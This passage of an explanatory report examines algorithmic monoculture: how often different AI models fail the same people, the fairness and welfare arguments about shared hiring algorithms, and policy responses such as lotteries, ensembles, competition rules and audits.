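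How developers can reduce joint failures depends on the cause. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, asked whether developers can train several accurate models on one dataset without all of them failing the same person. Their mathematical results cover yes-or-no classifiers, not language models. If a model fails someone because of chance events during training, such as its random starting point, retraining on the same data can help. Under certain conditions, the probability that every version fails that person falls exponentially with the number of versions.

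Retraining a model on the same dataset can't help a person if the dataset contains nobody like them. If a group makes up one in 1,000 people, a random sample of 1,000 people has a 37% chance of including no one from the group. With a sample of 5,000, the chance falls to 0.7%. When the group is missing, every model trained on the sample may reject its qualified members. Companies that train on much the same web pages may have a similar problem. If so, adding a model from another supplier wouldn't add the missing information.

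### Does the company's name predict independence?

Whether two models come from the same company is a weak guide to whether they fail together. On HELM, pairs from the same company agreed on only slightly more of their errors than other pairs, and in the résumé test the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Models from different companies can derive from the same parent model, and Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) found in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* that models trained on the same parent's outputs tend to share security weaknesses. Copies of a single model can also be made to behave less alike. When Begin and colleagues assigned ten copies different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, the correlation fell from 0.60 to 0.44, close to the 0.40 they got by mixing two companies' models.

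Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, searched the models' writing for a better predictor of correlated failure. They gave 38 models 100 open-ended prompts, collected about 50 answers per prompt from each model, and ran the text through a file-compression program. Such programs save space by finding repeated patterns, so if two models' answers compress much better together than separately, the models probably write in similar ways. The researchers subtracted the similarity that comes merely from using the same characters equally often.

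They then tested the models on ten unrelated benchmarks and measured how often each pair gave the same wrong answer. Their baseline accounted for wrong options that the other models often chose, which meets part of Jo and colleagues' objection. After adjusting for ability and similarity of meaning, pairs that wrote less alike shared fewer failures on all ten benchmarks. Excess joint failure was 0.167 for the pairs that wrote most alike and about half that, 0.086, for those that wrote least alike, on a scale where 0 is chance. Similarity of meaning barely predicted shared failures when they adjusted only for ability.

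The relationship is consistent but modest, with an average correlation of −0.22. Even the least similar pairs failed together more often than they would by chance. A buyer could run this test without access to a model's training data or internal workings. But Tieman and Markou studied only pairs of existing models and did not test whether a group of models chosen for their differences would fail less often. For a particular use, a buyer can get more direct evidence by running the candidate models on the same real cases and counting how often all of them are wrong.

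## Is one shared model worse than many, and what should be done?

Knowing exactly how often several models fail together would not settle how much those shared failures matter. Critics argue that monoculture is unfair to people whom every system rejects, and that firms sharing a tool can make worse choices overall. Most of the debate is about hiring, where the number of jobs limits how many people can succeed, so its conclusions don't easily apply to uses such as medical diagnosis.

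### The case against sharing

One employer after another rejected a job applicant named Kyle Behm. He eventually learned that they all used the same hiring algorithm, which seems to have marked him down because of a mental health condition. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) take this story from a book by Cathy O'Neil to illustrate an objection to monoculture that they later dispute.

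Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman developed that objection in 2022. They accept that a single employer with an arbitrary criterion doesn't wrong the people it turns down, provided it isn't discriminating or breaking a promise. Those people can try elsewhere unless the whole sector uses the same tool. In that case, exclusion from work or credit is serious enough to need a justification. There is none if the criterion is arbitrary, and even accuracy may not be enough, since it benefits the employers rather than the people they exclude. In *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023), Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues agree that a well-justified tool can still need changing if too many opportunities depend on it.

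*Picking on the Same Person* reached a similar conclusion, starting from the ideal that people should relate to one another as equals. If institutions keep turning away the same people, those people end up with lower standing in society, no matter how accurate each institution's decisions are on average.

These arguments are compatible with a shared algorithm improving decisions overall. But Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that a shared algorithm can make decisions worse overall, even if it is more accurate than the firms' own methods. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a vendor's more accurate ranking, which is identical for both. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

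When two firms hire in turn using the same vendor's ranking, the second firm gets the vendor's second-ranked candidate. The second hire reflects a fresh assessment only if the firms rank candidates themselves. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to a committee with two places to fill, which can either hire the top two people on its list or hire the first and rank the rest again the next day.

The result depends on two conditions. First, when two independent and equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top name on either list must still be better, on average, than the second name on that list, which makes an independent ranking worth having. Second, a firm that hires second must do better, on average, when the firm that hired first used a less accurate ranking and so left better candidates behind.

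Now suppose the vendor starts out exactly as accurate as the firms and gradually improves. At first, a firm whose rival uses the vendor would rather rank candidates itself. Eventually the vendor becomes just accurate enough that each firm prefers it whatever the other does. At that point, a firm gains almost nothing by switching, but it hurts its rival, which now has to hire after a more accurate competitor. Both firms switch, and both do worse than if neither had. This resembles Braess's paradox, in which a new road can slow down every driver.

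The loss disappears once the shared ranking is accurate enough. Whether the conditions for a loss hold also depends on the kind of errors in the rankings. They always hold in the Mallows model, where a ranking is less likely the more pairs of candidates it puts in the wrong order. In another standard model, Plackett-Luce, sharing makes no difference. The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples are small. Sharing lowers the total quality of the hires by about 4% in one example, and in another, with three firms and four candidates, it lowers each firm's average result from 0.552 to 0.551.

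### With a fixed number of jobs

Manish Raghavan, who co-wrote that result, now argues with Brian Hedden that monoculture is less of a problem than its critics think. Their main reply to the exclusion argument is that sharing an algorithm doesn't change the number of jobs.

Suppose A, B and C apply to two firms that hire one person each, one after the other, and every ranking of the candidates is equally likely. If the firms share a ranking, there are six possible orders, and C gets no job in the two that put C last. If each firm has its own ranking, there are 36 combinations. C gets no job if the first firm hires A and the second prefers B to C, which happens in 2 × 3 = 6 of them, or if the first hires B and the second prefers A to C, which happens in another 6. That makes 12 of 36, or one in three, the same as with a shared ranking. With separate rankings, C can miss out when both firms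 rank C second.

If ten services are independent and each can accept any number of people, they will almost never all fail the same person. But employers with a fixed number of jobs have to limit how many people they accept.

Sharing one model changes who gets the jobs. In *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, Peng and Garg (2023) modelled a market in which applicants prefer some firms to others and firms see only noisy estimates of how good each applicant is. Under monoculture, all firms use the same score, so an applicant who scores above the cutoff gets an offer from every firm, and everyone who gets a job gets their first choice. Under polyculture, each firm has its own score and an applicant needs only one above the cutoff, so the cutoff is higher. As the number of firms grows, almost all the applicants who pass it are the best ones. Monoculture therefore gives successful applicants jobs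 they like better, but it leaves out some strong applicants whom the shared score underrates.

Peng and Garg's result for polyculture holds only if errors are independent and extreme errors are rare. If extreme errors are common, an applicant's highest score mostly reflects luck. The model also assumes that all firms value the same qualities. Peng and Garg expect monoculture to do more harm where firms' needs differ, because one score can't reflect an applicant's fit with a particular firm. But polyculture favours people who can afford many applications, since each one is another chance of a high score. US students who applied to 15 or more colleges through the Common Application were 2.5 times as likely as others to have attended a private high school.

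Hedden and Raghavan argue that a shared system can have the advantages of both shared and separate models if it is an ensemble, a combination of many models. They simulated firms hiring from 1,000 candidates, each firm with its own noisy estimate of every candidate. The ensemble averaged all these estimates and gave every firm the result. Firms hired slightly better candidates with the ensemble than with separate rankings, and an ordinary shared ranking did clearly worse than either.

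In the simulation, the firms' errors were independent, which makes averaging look more effective than it would be with real models. At the correlation that Begin and colleagues measured between different language models, averaging ten estimates would reduce error only about as much as averaging two independent ones.

### Learning who is good

A shared algorithm may explore too little, which Hedden and Raghavan find perhaps the most compelling objection. If the best candidate has bad luck early on, a system that always recommends whoever looks best may never try that person again. In one simulation, 1,000 people in turn chose between two options of unknown quality, always taking the one with the better record. The group failed more often to identify the better option when everyone saw the same record than when separate groups kept their own. Hedden and Raghavan proved that this holds in general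 if the process runs long enough.

Hiring forces some exploration, because firms can't all employ the same person. When the simulation included this limit, separate rankings still did better than an ordinary shared ranking. But an ensemble chose better workers than either and learned about as much as the separate rankings. Hedden and Raghavan also note that large platforms already experiment by sometimes showing results that don't look best.

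They also expect competition to limit the damage, since a firm can profit by finding good people the shared algorithm overlooks. They cite a proof that when firms can choose their own sources of information, the total quality of hires is at least half the best possible, and usually much closer to the best. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also finds no grave risk to overall welfare in its model of a hiring market. But a guarantee of half is weak reassurance, and it applies to the total rather than to any one applicant.

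Competition also helps only if decision-makers respond to it. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) studies freight markets in which language models act for shippers. It describes an experiment in which people chose differently from one another when doing so was rewarded, but language models' choices stayed about as similar as before. In the freight market, the models agreed strongly on the first day, and whether they kept agreeing depended on the market's institutions.

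### A chance to be considered

Creel makes a narrower argument about screening in an unpublished manuscript that Hedden and Raghavan discuss. Many employers use an algorithm only to decide which applications a recruiter will read. Creel holds that applicants have had a chance at a job only if a person considers them. If every employer uses the same screen, recruiters everywhere read the same applications. She argues that the people left out could reasonably reject this system if a cheap alternative would reduce exclusion rather than shift it onto others.

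Hedden and Raghavan answer that a sports team that misses the playoffs still had a chance at the championship when the season began. They accept that an interview may bring practice or confidence, but they see little benefit in a recruiter reading an application if the applicant never hears about it and doesn't get the job.

Hedden and Raghavan's reply that the number of jobs is fixed is weaker at the screening stage, because employers can consider many more people than they hire. Pymetrics, for example, recommended more than half of applications. A recruiter may also notice something the algorithm missed, so being shortlisted can change who gets the job. Hedden and Raghavan leave the recruiter's role out of their analysis because they assume that algorithms make the whole decision. More varied screening would still leave the same number of people without work, but recruiters could consider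 more of them.

The same people might also miss out year after year. Hedden and Raghavan expect any decent algorithm to use new credentials and recent performance, and they show that separate rankings can also leave out the same person twice. But real systems may update slowly. Pymetrics reused game results for 330 days, which is a long time for someone who needs a job.

### When one person's success costs nobody else a place

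The argument from a fixed number of jobs doesn't apply to medical diagnosis or coding, where more people can succeed without anyone else losing out. A correct diagnosis for one patient doesn't prevent a correct diagnosis for another, and the same is true of working code at different companies. Hedden and Raghavan extend the fixed-number argument to college places and, roughly, to loans, but leave medicine and criminal justice to future work.

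In these settings, the accuracy of a shared model has to be weighed against the harm of simultaneous failure. Suppose ten services could share a model that errs on 1% of cases, or use ten independent models that each err on 2%. For a million people who deal with all ten services:

| | One shared model, 1% error | Ten independent models, 2% error |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures per person | 0.1 | 0.2 |
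| Total failures | 100,000 | 200,000 |
| People with at least one failure | 10,000 | about 183,000 |
| Chance that all ten fail the same person | 1% | about 10⁻¹⁷ |
| People failed by all ten | 10,000 | effectively none |

The shared model halves the number of failures but concentrates them on 10,000 people. If failure by all ten services is only ten times as bad as one failure, the shared model does half as much harm. The two arrangements do equal harm when failure by all ten is 20 times as bad as one failure, and beyond that the separate models are better. For ten apps that suggest restaurants, sharing a model is clearly better. For ten hospitals that a patient with an unusual disease might visit for a diagnosis, sharing could easily be worse, because one hospital that gets it right can make up for the others' mistakes.

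Real models' errors are correlated, which weakens the case for using separate ones. If two services share a model that errs on 1% of cases, both fail on that 1%. If they instead use different models that each err on 2% of cases, with an error correlation of 0.4, both fail on about 0.8%. Joint failures fall only slightly, while each service makes twice as many errors. Less accurate models are worth accepting only if they fail on different cases.

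### What could be done

Employers could randomise some hiring decisions, as Creel and Hellman proposed. Jain and colleagues support this where an algorithm can't reliably tell applicants apart. Suppose a shared model puts someone just below the cutoff at ten employers. If each employer independently gave such applicants a 20% chance of an interview, the chance of ten rejections would fall from 100% to about 11%. The employers would lose little if they limited the lottery to applicants of similar promise, but some people just above the cutoff would lose interviews. A lottery makes no sense for diagnoses, because they don't involve allocating scarce places.

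An ensemble of models would reduce the number of errors. But if every organisation used the same ensemble, each remaining error would still affect all of them, and an outage could still stop them all. Someone would also have to pay for every model and the data it uses. Hedden and Raghavan concede that combining the judgements of individual hiring managers might defeat the purpose of having an algorithm.

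Jain and colleagues' broader goal is algorithmic pluralism, in which no set of algorithms severely limits people's access to opportunity. They argue that only variety in who gets opportunities matters for its own sake, not variety in models, criteria, procedures or decision-makers. They imagine a society where one algorithm gives 99% of people a good life and excludes a different 1% each year. Nobody stays excluded, even though there is only one decision-maker. Ten vendors that reject the same people would do worse by this standard. In practice, employers could test for different skills or let applicants explain a gap in their employment. Employers would have more work and perhaps less accurate screening, and applicants might have to prepare for several kinds of test.

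Creel and Hellman also suggested making it illegal for one company or algorithm to dominate a whole sector of hiring or lending. For foundation models, such a rule would work against the economics of the industry. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, explain that training a leading model costs a lot while serving another customer costs little, which pushes the market towards a natural monopoly. They prefer to keep the market open to newcomers by reviewing mergers and making it easier for customers to switch models. As a last resort, they would break companies up by function, for example by separating model developers from cloud computing firms, which could curb a company's power but wouldn't by itself create a second model.

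More competition could also make AI less safe if developers rush out products and cut back on safety research. Vipra and Korinek note that a few developers may be easier to monitor than many, but monopoly profits could pay for faster development of dangerous capabilities. They therefore want regulators to treat leading developers somewhat like public utilities, with standards for reliability and safety. Such standards would reduce shared faults without requiring more models.

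Finding out who depends on which systems would help regulators decide where these measures are worthwhile. In their 2026 hiring study, Bommasani and colleagues recommend that US agencies monitor how many employers rely on the same algorithms and use their investigative powers to obtain vendors' records, which can show the same applicant's results at many employers. Agencies already collect reports from employers, but these contain only anonymous totals, so agencies can't use them to detect that one person was rejected everywhere they applied. Linking records creates a privacy risk, and where that risk rules out linking, the study suggests tracking how long people's job searches last. It also recommends testing for racial disparities at each position rather than in pooled figures.

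None of the laws the study discusses requires lotteries, ensembles, a minimum number of vendors, or any measurement of rejection across employers. New York City's Local Law 144 provides for bias audits of hiring algorithms, but employers have discretion over whether it applies to them, and the official example appears to pool data from several employers. The EU's AI Act treats hiring systems as high-risk. Bommasani and colleagues say the resulting duties start on 2 August 2026, though the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay them. US discrimination law covers groups defined by traits such as race or sex, so it may not protect someone whom every employer rejects for another reason.

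Last, the study recommends that legislators consider requiring hiring vendors to give researchers access to their data. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires this of online platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU. Vipra and Korinek propose a similar rule for foundation models, along with disclosure of the kinds of data used to build them, which would help researchers test whether shared components cause joint failures. Access rules would reduce companies' secrecy and would need safeguards for applicants' privacy. Without such rules, researchers depend on vendors that volunteer their data, such as pymetrics, and Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may discourage other vendors from sharing theirs.
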